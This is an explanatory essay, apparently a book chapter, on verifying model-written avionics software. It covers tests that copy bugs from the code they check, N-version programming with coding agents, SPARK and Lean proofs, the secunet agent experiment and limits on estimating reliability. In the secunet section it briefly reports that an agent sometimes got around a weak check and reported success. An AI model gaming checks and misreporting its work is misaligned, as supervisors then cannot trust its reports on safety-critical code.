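The easiest way to get tests from a model is to show it the code and ask for them. If the code is wrong, the model may treat the faulty behaviour as intended.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, measured the effect with eleven models and 470 short programming problems. Each model wrote tests after seeing different combinations of the problem description and a correct or incorrect program. A test counted as correct if the correct program passed it. The researchers also measured how many of a set of faulty programs the correct tests detected. These are averages over the three collections of problems:

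| What the model saw | Correct tests | Lines covered | Faulty programs detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description and correct code | 73.9% | 96.8% | 47.4% |
| Description only | 72.4% | 95.5% | 40.6% |
| Description and incorrect code | 47.1% | 86.5% | 38.1% |

When the model was given incorrect code, more than half the tests it wrote were wrong, even though it also had a correct description. Leaving the code out restored nearly all of the lost accuracy, but only a small part of the lost ability to detect faults. On 41 tasks from real projects, fault detection fell from 13.5% with correct code to 7.1% with incorrect code. That comparison is rougher because the researchers started with 993 tasks and kept only the few for which the models produced any correct tests.

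The models dated from 2023 and 2024, but newer ones have the same weakness. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, tested 13 configurations of 2025 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, on 318 Java methods with real bugs. They ran every test on both the faulty method and its repaired version. A misguided test treats the buggy behavior as correct, so it passes on the faulty version and fails on the repaired one, while an effective test does the reverse.

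Of the tests the models wrote from the repaired code, 0.46% were misguided and 8.51% were effective. Of those they wrote from the faulty code, 3.84% were misguided and 2.98% were effective. These shares are small because a faulty method usually behaves correctly on most inputs, so most tests give the same result on both versions. Among the tests that could reveal a difference, the share that required the buggy behavior to pass rose from about 5% to 56%.

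The models that wrote the most effective tests from repaired code also wrote the most misguided tests from faulty code (a correlation of 0.90). A model that is good at inferring what code does will also describe a bug accurately, so better models may not remove the problem. For the airspeed code, a capable model might infer that a "not a number" reading resets the counter and write a test to confirm that the firmware doesn't flag a source that sends one. The test would pass, then fail when someone fixed the fault.

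### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Tests that repeat the code's mistake are a case of common-cause error. The mistake can be as small as a habit. A programmer comparing decimal numbers in a test often allows a small tolerance:

```c
if (fabsf(output - expected) > 0.1f) {
    fail();
}
```

If the airspeed code outputs "not a number", the comparison in the test is false, so the test passes. The test contains the same mistake as the code, and a model that made the mistake in one could easily repeat it in the other.

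One remedy is to have different people do the work separately and hope that they make different mistakes. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers proposed having several teams write their own versions of the same program, running all the versions together, and using the output that the majority produced. If two versions each failed on one input in a thousand and their failures were unrelated, both would fail on only one input in a million.

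John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in 1986. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) describe the experiment and their own repeat of it in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. In the original experiment, 27 graduate and undergraduate students at two universities each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification, without communicating. To decide whether to launch an interceptor missile, the program had to check a set of radar points against 15 mostly geometric conditions, such as whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and combine the results according to a table of rules.

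Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it, and all 27 did. They then ran each program on a million random inputs and compared its 241 output bits for each input with those of a reference program, counting a single wrong bit as a failure. From each program's own failure rate, they calculated how often two or more should fail on the same input if their failures were independent. Coincident failures exceeded that rate by far more than chance could explain, and the researchers rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. The same team later traced most of the coincident failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in the geometry.

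The students shared a specification and much of their education, and some inputs are harder for everyone. The experiment shows that working separately is not enough to justify multiplying failure rates to estimate how rarely the software will fail, but it doesn't give a rate that applies to professional teams or other programs. Its count of failures may be too low, because a mistake that the programs shared with the reference would not register as a failure.

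### Coding agents repeat the experiment

Ron and colleagues gave the same specification to 23 models running in five coding-agent tools. Each model wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal, for 69 attempts in all. Forty-eight of the programs passed the 200 entry tests. Of those, 27 made no mistakes in a million further tests, while the worst failed 10,469 of them.

Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Using different programming languages did little to prevent shared failures. Of 146 pairs of failing programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Using different tools helped only slightly, with failures matching exactly in 55% of failing pairs from different tools and 65% from the same tool.

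Most of the shared failures came from one geometric error. To check whether three points fit inside a circle, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a straight line, the circle through all three is very large, but a much smaller circle around the two end points also contains the third. Programs with this error reported that the points didn't fit when they did.

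The researchers also simulated majority voting with every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. Ron and colleagues call this strong evidence for the method. However, any group with at least two faultless programs can't fail, because those two always outvote the third, and by simple counting 10,296 of the 11,844 groups that never failed were of this kind. None of the accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed, so using only Codex would have worked better than voting, though nobody could have known this beforehand.

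Voting removed the rare mistakes made by individual programs. The worst group failed only 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst program. But at least 5% of the groups failed that many times, because most of their programs had the circle error. The models may also have seen solutions to this famous specification in training, so they may not write as many faultless programs for a private avionics project.

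The 2025 analysis by Kim and colleagues, cited in the discussion of code review, suggests that models from different companies can make the same mistakes on tasks other than testing. A team that has one company's model write the airspeed code and another's write the tests gets some protection, but it can't count on the two making different mistakes.

### Separating the tests from the code

The remedy with the best evidence is to have the model write tests from the requirement without seeing the code. Zhao and colleagues tried a version of this in which a model first described what the faulty method was meant to do, and the description then replaced the code in the prompt. On average, the models found bugs in 73 of the 318 methods, up from 45. With both the description and the code in the prompt, the average was only 52, so most of the improvement came from removing the code. Avionics projects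 already have low-level requirements, which are a better basis for tests than a model's guess at the intention behind faulty code.

Some of these tests can be generated automatically. In *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics*, Sun, Brain and colleagues used a bounded model checker to generate tests from low-level requirements written in a formal language. The checker never uses the code, so the tests are independent of it. But any mistake in a requirement carries over to the tests derived from it. If the requirement doesn't say what should happen when a source sends "not a number", neither a second engineer nor a model checker has a stated result to test against.

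Teams can check how good their tests are by planting faults. In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, such as 15 in place of 10 or "at least" in place of "more than", and runs the tests on every copy. The four MC/DC tests would not detect the change from 10 to 15 knots, so the tester would know to add one at 12. According to *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, the share of planted faults that a test suite detects is a better guide than statement or branch coverage to its ability to find real faults. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) found that existing tests of open-source agent software had only limited success in detecting faults planted in the code that works with the model's responses.

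*Who Verifies the Builder?* describes MuTAP, a tool that shows a model the planted faults its tests missed so that it can write better tests. Some planted changes have no effect, and somebody has to recognise that no test could detect them. For example, if code picks the larger of two readings, replacing "more than" with "at least" changes which one it picks when they are equal, but the answer is the same. Mutation tools also make small changes to existing code, so they are unlikely to plant a fault that resembles a case the programmer forgot.

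Another check is to run the code and an independent implementation on millions of random inputs and compare the outputs. A second airspeed program that sorts the readings would probably handle "not a number" differently from one that uses minimums and maximums, so the team would see different outputs. Somebody would then have to decide which program is right. If both programs contain the same mistake, as with the circles, their outputs match and the comparison doesn't reveal it.

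Finally, engineers run the compiled firmware on its real processor, connected to equipment that imitates the sensors and the rest of the aircraft. This is called hardware-in-the-loop testing, and it can reveal missed deadlines, faulty converters and wiring mistakes that a desktop test can't. It is worthwhile even for code with a formal proof, since tests have caught defects after a proof had passed. But the tests run in real time. Each test of the airspeed flag takes at least a second, so a million of them would occupy a test rig for more than 11 days. Engineers therefore have to choose which faults to simulate, and they may leave out the same ones that the programmers forgot.

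### A route across Mars

In December 2025, a model planned two drives for the Perseverance rover on Mars. Thorough checks were already in place. Signals take about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so operators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) can't steer the rover directly. They plan a series of waypoints, send them and see the result later. The rover's own navigation system avoids obstacles between waypoints but can't plan far ahead.

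Anthropic's model Claude chose the waypoints for the Perseverance rover's drives on 8 and 10 December, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). It worked from orbital images and data on the slope of the ground. The engineers had also supplied information from years of driving the rover. Claude joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticised and revised its own plan, and wrote the commands in the rover's specialised language.

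The engineers then ran the commands through a simulator they use every day, checking more than 500,000 variables for the rover's position and possible hazards. They also reviewed the route themselves. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that they made only minor changes. The drivers divided the route more finely in one narrow corridor, after ground images that Claude had not seen showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly than the orbital images had. Perseverance covered 210 metres on the first drive and 246 on the second. The engineers estimate that using Claude this way will halve route-planning time.

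The drives show that a model can do skilled planning work in a specialised language when experts give it good information. The rover never drove the unedited route, so we don't know what would have happened without the review. Two successes are also compatible with a fairly high failure rate.

The checks worked well partly because they did not depend on Claude. JPL's engineers had built and used the simulator before Claude was involved, and the ground images were new evidence about the same terrain. An agent that writes the airspeed code, its tests and a simulated probe from one misunderstood requirement has no independent check. Its simulated probe might never send "not a number", and then all the tests would pass even if the code mishandled that value.

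The engineers could also inspect the whole route before using it, since a route is a finite list of points for one stretch of ground on one day. If something looks wrong, the rover can wait for new instructions. Flight code, by contrast, has to respond to years of readings that nobody has seen yet. Engineers could build an equally good simulator for the airspeed firmware, with ice forming on the probes one at a time or together, but the firmware produces 50 outputs a second, so they could not check each one before the pilots see it.

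## Proving the code correct

A formal proof of the airspeed selector, the routine that picks the middle of three readings, covers every possible set of readings, whereas a test covers only one. An engineer writes a specification of the routine, and a tool then tries to prove mathematically that the code always meets it.

### From contract to proof

For a single routine, the specification usually takes the form of a contract. Its precondition limits what other code may pass to the routine, and its postcondition describes what must be true when the routine returns. Here is a contract for the selector in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for proof, with speeds in whole knots:

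```ada
function Middle (A, B, C : Integer) return Integer with
  Pre  => A in 0 .. 600 and B in 0 .. 600 and C in 0 .. 600,
  Post =>
    --  at least two readings are no higher than the result
    ((A <= Middle'Result and B <= Middle'Result) or
     (A <= Middle'Result and C <= Middle'Result) or
     (B <= Middle'Result and C <= Middle'Result))
    and
    --  at least two readings are no lower than the result
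    ((A >= Middle'Result and B >= Middle'Result) or
     (A >= Middle'Result and C >= Middle'Result) or
     (B >= Middle'Result and C >= Middle'Result));
```

The first half of the postcondition rules out any result below the middle reading, and the second half rules out any result above it. The programmer can use any method that meets it, such as sorting the readings or using the formula given earlier, max(min(a, b), min(max(a, b), c)).

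The proof tool turns the code and the contract into proof obligations, logical formulas that must all be true if the code meets the contract. The main obligation here is that the code's result satisfies the postcondition for any three whole numbers from 0 to 600. The tool sends each obligation to a solver, a program that looks for values that would make it false. If the solver shows that no such values exist, it has discharged the obligation. Otherwise it finds a counterexample or stops without an answer.

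Suppose the programmer types "min" instead of the inner "max". For readings of 142, 140 and 95, the code still returns 140, so an obvious test passes. A solver would find a case such as 95, 140 and 142, where the code returns 95 even though only one reading is that low.

Each call to the selector also creates proof obligations, because the caller has to guarantee that every reading is between 0 and 600. Something must therefore handle "not a number" and other impossible values before the call. Proofs depend on assumptions like this range, and Moy and Ledinot advise teams to know, understand and justify every one (*Testing or Formal Verification*, 2013).

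A solver can fail to prove code that is correct. Loops often cause this, because the tool needs an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop, and someone has to find one strong enough for the proof. Finding invariants and writing contracts have traditionally been much of the work in a proof project, which is why few companies outside aviation, rail and security have paid for one.

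### Code that can't crash and code that gives the right answer

Two proved programs can have very different guarantees. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) distinguishes three strengths of proof in SPARK. The weakest shows that the program never reads a variable before giving it a value. The next shows that the program has no run-time errors, such as dividing by zero, reading past the end of a list, or calculating a number too large for its variable. The strongest shows functional correctness, meaning that the code computes what its contract requires.

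The airspeed flag shows what the middle level can catch. The C code given earlier adds one to a counter, without limit, in every cycle in which a source disagrees. If the counter has eight bits, it reaches its maximum of 255 after just over five seconds and then returns to zero, which could lower the flag on a source that is still wrong. A test that stops once the flag goes up would miss this. In SPARK, the addition creates an obligation to prove that the new value fits in the variable, and the solver can't prove it until the programmer adds a limit.

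The tool generates proof obligations for run-time errors automatically because the language defines those errors, but it has no rule for which airspeed is correct. An airspeed selector that always returns zero has no run-time errors, so only a contract written by someone who knows what the selector is for will rule it out.

### A proved selector in a faulty system

A contract can also be too weak. If it requires only that the result be one of the three readings, code that always returns the first reading satisfies it. When the sources read 95, 142 and 140 knots, that firmware outputs 95 even though every proof obligation has been met.

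The full contract excludes that code, but it can't ensure that the selector receives correct inputs. If the calling code passes source 1 twice and leaves out source 2, the middle of the three values is always source 1's reading. If that probe fails, its faulty reading goes to the display, which the three sources were meant to prevent. The proof still holds because all three values are valid speeds. It also holds when two iced probes read 90 and 92 and the healthy one reads 140, because the contract requires the middle value, 92.

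In C, a routine can give a wrong result because of where the caller tells it to store that result. *AutoFraming* (Zhou, Luo and Xu, 2026) describes a routine that adds the first two numbers in a list and stores the sum at an address chosen by the caller. For 3 and 5 it should store 8. A model-based tool wrote a contract for this routine, and a proof tool proved every required condition. But the contract allows the caller to choose the address of the second number. If the caller does so, the routine copies the 3 over the 5 before adding, and stores 6. The contract needed a clause requiring that the two areas of memory not overlap. The paper's own method analyses the code to find such clauses before a model writes the contract, and it got the memory conditions right for 92.9% of 84 functions from real systems.

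### The secunet experiment

In July 2026, Philipp reported an experiment at secunet, a German security company, in which coding agents wrote a large collection of security software in SPARK and proved properties of it. The collection includes encryption routines, software for secure connections and a chat client that runs without a general-purpose operating system, as much firmware does. Lockheed Martin had chosen SPARK in 1997 for control software on the C-130J transport aircraft, according to Moy's *Formal program verification in avionics certification* (2017).

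An agent wrote tests, contracts and code from a published standard or a description in English. It then ran the tests and GNATprove, SPARK's proof tool, and revised its work in response to any errors. The agent followed a file of instructions on writing provable SPARK, and after each project it added what it had learned to the file. Philipp switched from GPT-5.5 to Claude Opus 4.8, mainly to save money, and noticed no change in quality. The solvers could not prove a few obligations, so the agent proved them step by step in Isabelle, a tool for building longer mathematical arguments.

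The human supervisor chose between designs, reviewed specifications and judged when the tools' feedback had stopped being useful, but wrote no code, contracts or proofs. Supervision mattered because the agent sometimes got around a weak check and reported success.

GNATprove verified all 49,280 proof obligations for 77,700 lines of code. The agents wrote 75,900 of those lines, which account for 44,241 of the obligations. A person wrote the rest, a hash map (a lookup table).

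| Software | What the proof establishes | Lines | Obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption library | Correct results for SHA-2, SHA-3, AES and X25519; only no run-time errors for the rest, including every post-quantum method | 33,100 | 34,820 |
| TLS 1.3 and chat client | No run-time errors | 15,000 | 3,496 |
| Certificate authority | Correct reading of certificates and web messages; only no run-time errors where it handles signatures | 17,300 | 2,696 |
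| IKEv2, for private networks | No run-time errors | 6,700 | 2,039 |
| SSH, for remote access | No run-time errors | 3,800 | 1,190 |
| Hash map, written by a person | Correct results | 1,800 | 5,039 |

The encryption routines proved to give correct results have short mathematical definitions, so their contracts are comparatively easy to write. None of the three programs for secure connections has a proof that it exchanges the right messages or that an attacker can't break it. In avionics, the airspeed selector resembles the encryption routines, while an autopilot that moves between a dozen modes is more like a connection protocol.

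The cost estimate comes from one routine, FrodoKEM, a method for agreeing on a secret key. A junior SPARK developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, to write a comparable version and prove it free of run-time errors. The agent needed about six hours of supervision:

240 ÷ 6 = 40.

Philipp lowers the figure to about 20 to allow for reviewing the work and preparing the instructions, and calls the comparison illustrative. The comparison doesn't cover proving that results are correct, since neither version of FrodoKEM had such a proof. FrodoKEM, another encryption method and the SSH prototype together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees. Even a fivefold saving would give a company that had ruled out proof because of its cost reason to reconsider. But the supervisor could tell a sound specification from a bad one, so the figure doesn't apply to non-experts.

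### Two defects that survived proof

FrodoKEM comes in several sizes. One step packs the bits of a message into a list of numbers, and the agent's code always put two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest size. Packing the wrong number of bits doesn't cause a run-time error, so GNATprove discharged every proof obligation. The code also passed the published test examples for the smallest size, and only the examples for the larger sizes exposed the defect.

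The other defect was in SSH, where the two ends of a connection each calculate the same encryption keys. They do this by hashing four items in a fixed order: a shared secret K, a summary H of the opening exchange, a letter X that identifies the key, and a session number. The agent swapped two of them:

Required: HASH(K, H, X, session number)

Written: HASH(K, X, H, session number)

GNATprove again discharged every proof obligation, because no contract specified the order. The opening exchange also appeared to work, since it depends on H but not on the finished keys. The error was found when the agent's code couldn't exchange the first encrypted message with OpenSSH, a widely used and independently written program. If the agent's code had been running at both ends, both would have calculated the same wrong keys and communicated normally.

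A stronger contract could have caught either defect if its author had read the standard correctly. An agent that misread the order of the four items might well have made the same mistake in the contract, which would be a common-cause error.

Encryption suits this kind of work because standards bodies publish worked examples and independent programs are available to test against. Airspeed firmware for a new aircraft has neither, so the company would have to create its own examples and simulator, and someone other than the code's author would have to decide what the right answers are.

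### How well models write proofs

In May 2026, finding proofs still looked like the hard part. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi et al., 2026) collected 1,006 programming-contest problems in Rust, each with a specification and a proof that the tool Verus accepts. The best of ten models, GPT-5.5, wrote correct code from the problem description for 97.5% of the problems. It wrote an adequate specification for 57.2% and, when given the code and specification, a valid proof for 13.8%. It produced all three together for only 6.8%.

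Five months later, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved the code correct for every problem in the benchmark. They make the verifier, Rust-Prover, which translates Rust code and its specification into theorems for Lean. Lean is a proof system in which a small core program checks each step. The benchmark then had 1,007 problems, which produced 1,325 theorems. Agents proved them all in about 35 hours for $1,792. The median time per proof was 3.4 minutes, and the median cost was $1.20.

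One of the problems is to reverse the digits of a number. The code repeatedly removes the last digit of the input and appends it to the answer. Opus found an invariant under which continuing from any point in this process gives the expected answer. It finished the proof in about two minutes.

GPT-5.5 had one attempt at each proof, while Opus could check and revise each one up to 40 times, so the jump from 13.8% to 100% doesn't measure progress between models. Serbanuta and colleagues also gave Opus the original Verus task for the 50 problems with the longest published proofs. It proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten, so feedback accounts for much of the difference. Opus may have seen the published Verus proofs in training, but nobody had previously written Lean proofs of these theorems.

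In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), an agent also succeeded beyond contest problems, proving all 217 lemmas in an expert-written library of safety proofs for parts of Rust's standard library, including code that lets several tasks share data. Cheaper models have improved too. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed every theorem it tried from a small sample of VeriContest, while Haiku 5.5 proved all ten at four of its five effort settings.

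Avionics code relies on floating-point arithmetic, which computers use for decimals, but Xie and colleagues excluded problems that need it from this benchmark because their tool doesn't support it. Rust-Prover has no model of it either, so Serbanuta and colleagues replaced one program's square root with a whole-number version. Airspeed firmware also uses a square root, to calculate speed from a pressure difference. Other tools do reproduce floating-point rounding, including the one that caught the faulty middle-value routine in the Lockheed Martin benchmark. But 1,325 proofs about whole numbers and lists are weak evidence that a model could prove floating-point code correct.

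### When the model writes the contract too

In both proof experiments, the statements to prove already existed. If the same agent writes the contract, the code and the proof, a completed proof can be very weak evidence that the code is correct.

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced a published method in which a model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof tool. On one set of simple problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, the statement of what a correct result must satisfy. For those programs, Dafny had checked that they ended and broke no rules of the language, but not that their answers were right. This is weak evidence about the model's ability, since the method's own example had no postcondition either, but it is a good reason to check what a reported verification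 rate counts.

The team's own system requires a postcondition that refers to a separate specification. Even so, 11% to 15% of its verified programs failed hidden tests. If the tests and tools were sound, the specifications for those programs omitted part of the problem.

*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,081 programs that Verus had accepted with model-written contracts. Only 42.3% passed three further checks for empty contracts, wrong verdicts on example cases, and differences from a reference contract. Many of the failures were inconclusive, because a tool may fail to prove that two equivalent contracts are the same. The example cases give firmer evidence, and 23.6% of the contracts failed at least one. For example, one routine was supposed to return the shortest of several lists. Its contract required a result of the right length but didn't require it to be one of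 the lists, so for [1, 2] and [3] it allowed [9].

Most of the models in that study were old, such as GPT-4o and Llama 4, and current ones would probably do better. *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (2026) describes a more encouraging case, in which agents wrote the code, specification and proof for an interpreter with 47 instructions, starting from requirements in English. The interpreter passed all 265 tests and did not crash on any of 98.2 million automatically generated inputs. However, a model wrote the tests, and the generated inputs checked only for crashes and hangs, so a misreading of the requirements could have gone undetected.

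People write incomplete contracts too. After experts had reviewed the VeriContest specifications, Xie and colleagues turned the postconditions into programs, tested them on wrong answers, and found that 60 were incomplete. One, for a routine that finds the first and last positions of a number in a list, accepted positions −9 and −8.

The same check would work on the airspeed contract. For readings of 142, 140 and 95, the tester submits 95 as the result. The full contract rejects it, but the weak one accepts it because it requires only that the result be one of the three readings. This reveals the weakness without anyone having to understand the logic, though somebody must know that 95 is wrong.

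In *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents*, Hickey (2026) proposes that people stop reading code and review only its specifications, which might take 25 lines for thousands of lines of code. His safeguards include planting faults in the code and confirming that the proof then fails. If the planted fault made the code return the second reading instead of the first, the code would still pass under the weak airspeed contract, which would show that the contract needs work. Hickey estimates that his approach would cut human review by more than 90%, but he hasn't measured the saving. He has measured part of the cost on five software components, where asking one model to specify and verify its own code cost up to 2.9 times as much as asking for the code alone.

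How much reading time proof saves also depends on the code. The selector's body fits on one line and its contract takes eleven, so a reviewer could read the code faster. Proof saves reviewers time when a long program has a short description, as a sorting routine or an encryption method does. A list of special cases for sensor faults may be as long in a contract as in C.

### What a proof of source code leaves open

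Even with a sound contract, the proof is about source code, and an aircraft runs a compiled program on a physical processor.

The selector's contract doesn't limit how long the routine takes, so a proved version could still miss its 20-millisecond deadline. Philipp met a related problem with encryption code, which can reveal a secret through small differences in how long it runs. Proofs of correct results don't cover these differences, and the agents had to rely on measuring tools. Airbus also uses formal analysis to calculate worst-case execution time and stack use, but applies it to the compiled program.

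A compiler can introduce errors into proved code. Some compiler options can also undermine the proof, such as the speed option that allows the compiler to delete checks for "not a number". Moy suggests a way to look for such errors. The team compiles the contracts into the program as run-time checks and runs the integration tests, then removes the checks and runs the tests again. A failed contract, or a difference between the two sets of outputs, suggests that the compiler caused an error. Because this method relies on testing, it can miss rare cases.

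The proof of the secunet software does not cover the code that handles network connections and draws random numbers from the operating system. GNATprove checks that other code uses this code according to its contract, and assumes that this code does what the contract specifies. Firmware that reads an airspeed sensor would probably need the same treatment. If a converter gets stuck on its last good reading, the stale reading will still satisfy the selector's precondition for the rest of the flight.

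### Proof in aviation guidance

Airbus was using proof on airliner software well before language models could help. In what it calls unit proof, engineers write the low-level requirements as preconditions and postconditions and write the C code, and a tool tries to prove that the code meets the requirements. Airbus has replaced some tests of individual routines with unit proof on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. Moy and Ledinot, whose co-authors include an Airbus engineer, report that it takes less effort overall than the tests it replaced, particularly when the software changes and the team has to repeat the checks. At Dassault, proof supports the analysis of how business-jet flight controls respond to abnormal inputs, and *Software is infrastructure* (2025) puts the saving at about one person-month per software release.

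Airbus had to agree its approach with the authorities as an alternative method, because the older guidance, DO-178B, relied on testing. DO-178C came with a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, which gives companies a recognised way to use proof as evidence. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts the supplement but doesn't allow a company to use it on its own. All the DO-178C objectives for the software level still apply, as adapted by the supplement.

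*Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, by Brown, Delseny and colleagues, explains the committee's thinking while it was drafting the supplement. Proof can replace many reviews and some tests, but testing the compiled program on its target computer remains mandatory. A team that wants certification credit for a proof of source code must also show that the compiler preserved the proven properties. If someone has translated an English requirement into formal notation, a review or analysis must confirm that the translation is faithful.

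MC/DC and other coverage measures make little sense for code that nobody has tested, so DO-333 replaces them with four activities. The team has to show that:

- it has fully verified each requirement and justified every assumption;
- the requirements give an output for every input condition, and input conditions for every output;
- no output depends on data that it shouldn't depend on;
- the program contains no code without a purpose.

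The second of these comes closest to validation. For the airspeed code, a tool could confirm that the contract gives a result for every set of three whole numbers from 0 to 600. But the contract can't express a missing reading, so the check would pass despite the gap in the original requirement. Moy and Ledinot acknowledge that formal methods can't find every missing requirement.

They also report that, from 1992 until they wrote in 2013, no death had been attributed to airborne software that failed to implement its requirements. If conventional methods already worked that well, proof could do little to make aircraft safer, and the main reason to use it was to save money. Some projects spent seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development. The case for proof is different for model-written code, because that safety record comes from software that people wrote, reviewed and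 tested at a human pace.

Companies were slow to adopt the supplement. According to Moy, no certification project had acknowledged using it by February 2017, largely because there was no general agreement on how to apply it. Moy manages SPARK at AdaCore, which sells the tools, so he has an interest in clearing up the confusion. His account is also almost ten years old. NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* apply three kinds of formal analysis to an example flight guidance system to show applicants and authorities what acceptable evidence might look like. A company must also consider whether to qualify the proof tool.

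AdaCore now sells GNAT Foundry, a product for model-written code. Its *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software*, from November 2026, says the product combines AI code generation with SPARK proof and requirements tracing, and advertises that it "proves every line". This is the vendor's description, and the secunet results suggest that a buyer should ask which properties the proofs cover. GNATprove also discharged every proof obligation for the SSH software, but those obligations covered only run-time errors, and the keys were still wrong.

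## Estimating how often the software will fail

Even software that has been proved correct can fail in service, so it would help to know how often the finished airspeed software will fail. Running software for a long time and counting the failures works well for ordinary programs, but not when failures must be as rare as aviation requires.

### What a clean test can show

Suppose a program fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). If that chance is below 5% for some value of λ, a clean test would be surprising, so the testers can rule out that rate with 95% confidence. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 makes λT equal to the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean test is therefore about

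3 ÷ T per hour.

To show a rate below one in a billion, the software has to run for three billion hours without a failure:

| Failure condition | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one unit | Time on 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

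If the software fails during the test and the team fixes it, the count of test hours starts again, because the earlier hours were spent testing a different program.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined the main ways around this problem and concluded that none worked. One is a reliability growth model. A program's failure rate falls as testers remove faults, and the model extends that trend to predict the rate after the latest correction. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to data from six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after one correction to 0.08% after six. If the trend continued, the program would reach their target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, after 23 corrections. But rarer faults take longer to appear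 in testing, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the last fault before the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

Another way is to run three versions of the program and take a majority vote. Engineers can multiply the versions' failure rates only if the versions fail independently, and even a long test may not reveal that they don't. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. That is a thousand times as often as they would if their failures were independent, yet a test lasting 100 years would most likely show no joint failure. A company that had three different models write the airspeed code might well get safer software by voting, but it couldn't measure how much safer.

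Faster testing is more promising, at least for a small program. The airspeed code runs 50 times a second in the aircraft, but a desktop computer might run it a million times a second. At that speed, one computer would run three billion hours' worth of cycles in about 17 years, and 1,000 computers would need about six days. Butler and Finelli thought faster testing would help only with slow systems, partly because testers also have to check whether each answer is right. Computing has become far cheaper since then, so the number of cycles is no longer the main obstacle for thirty lines of code.

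Choosing the inputs is difficult because the result applies to flight only if each kind of input occurs as often in the test as it does in service. Nobody knows with anything like the precision needed how often two probes ice up together. If the program that generates the inputs never sends "not a number", the 1,000 computers will finish their six days without exposing the faulty comparison.

### Using evidence from before the test

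Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached much the same conclusion in 1993 from Bayesian statistics, in which an engineer starts with a degree of belief and updates it as evidence arrives. Suppose the engineer starts with no view about the failure rate, treating all rates as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the chance of another s hours without one is then

t ÷ (t + s).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the software has a 99% chance of completing a ten-hour flight without failing, but only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing. To justify confidence in a rate of one failure per billion hours, the engineer would need to start with very strong evidence. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* describes the levels of reliability that people can scientifically justify as "relatively modest".

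Later researchers have looked for ways to supply that starting evidence. In an invented example, proofs and reviews make engineers 90% sure that the airspeed code has no faults. If a fault would cause a failure every 10,000 hours on average, then 30,000 hours of testing without a failure reduce the chance that it exists from 10% to about half a percent. If it would cause a failure only every ten million hours, the same test leaves the chance at almost 10%. Testing therefore mainly increases the engineers' confidence that the code has no faults that cause frequent failures.

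Littlewood and John Rushby later analysed a system that pairs a full-featured program with a backup simple enough to be perfect. Suppose the main program fails on one demand in 10,000, and there is one chance in 100 that the backup contains any fault. The chance that both fail on a given demand is then at most

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid here, unlike with two ordinary versions, because a perfect backup works on every input, including the hard ones. But someone still has to justify the figure of one in 100.

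Ashmore (2014), writing from a British defence laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case. He accepts that this is unlikely to be practical in every case, which makes it a poor objective for a standard. But he warns that companies that merely follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk where reliability can be measured.

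### A process in place of a probability

DO-178C avoids the problem by setting objectives for the development process and assigning software no failure probability. But no experiment has proved that a disciplined team will leave few faults behind, either. Butler and Finelli point out that no experiment can establish that a development method produces software this reliable, because it would require the same impossibly long tests.

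In 1993 Butler and Finelli expected major disasters to become more frequent unless methods for life-critical software changed greatly. For airborne software, that prediction looks too pessimistic, because twenty years later Moy and Ledinot reported that no deaths in service had been attributed to code that failed its requirements.

But people wrote that software, and a company knows how it trained an engineer and how that engineer's earlier work turned out. It can also ask the engineer why a line of code is there. A reviewer can't find a model's reasons in the enormous number of calculations that produce its code, and the explanation the model writes afterwards may not describe how it arrived at the code. The supplier may also replace the model between projects, so good results from one version are only partial evidence about the next.

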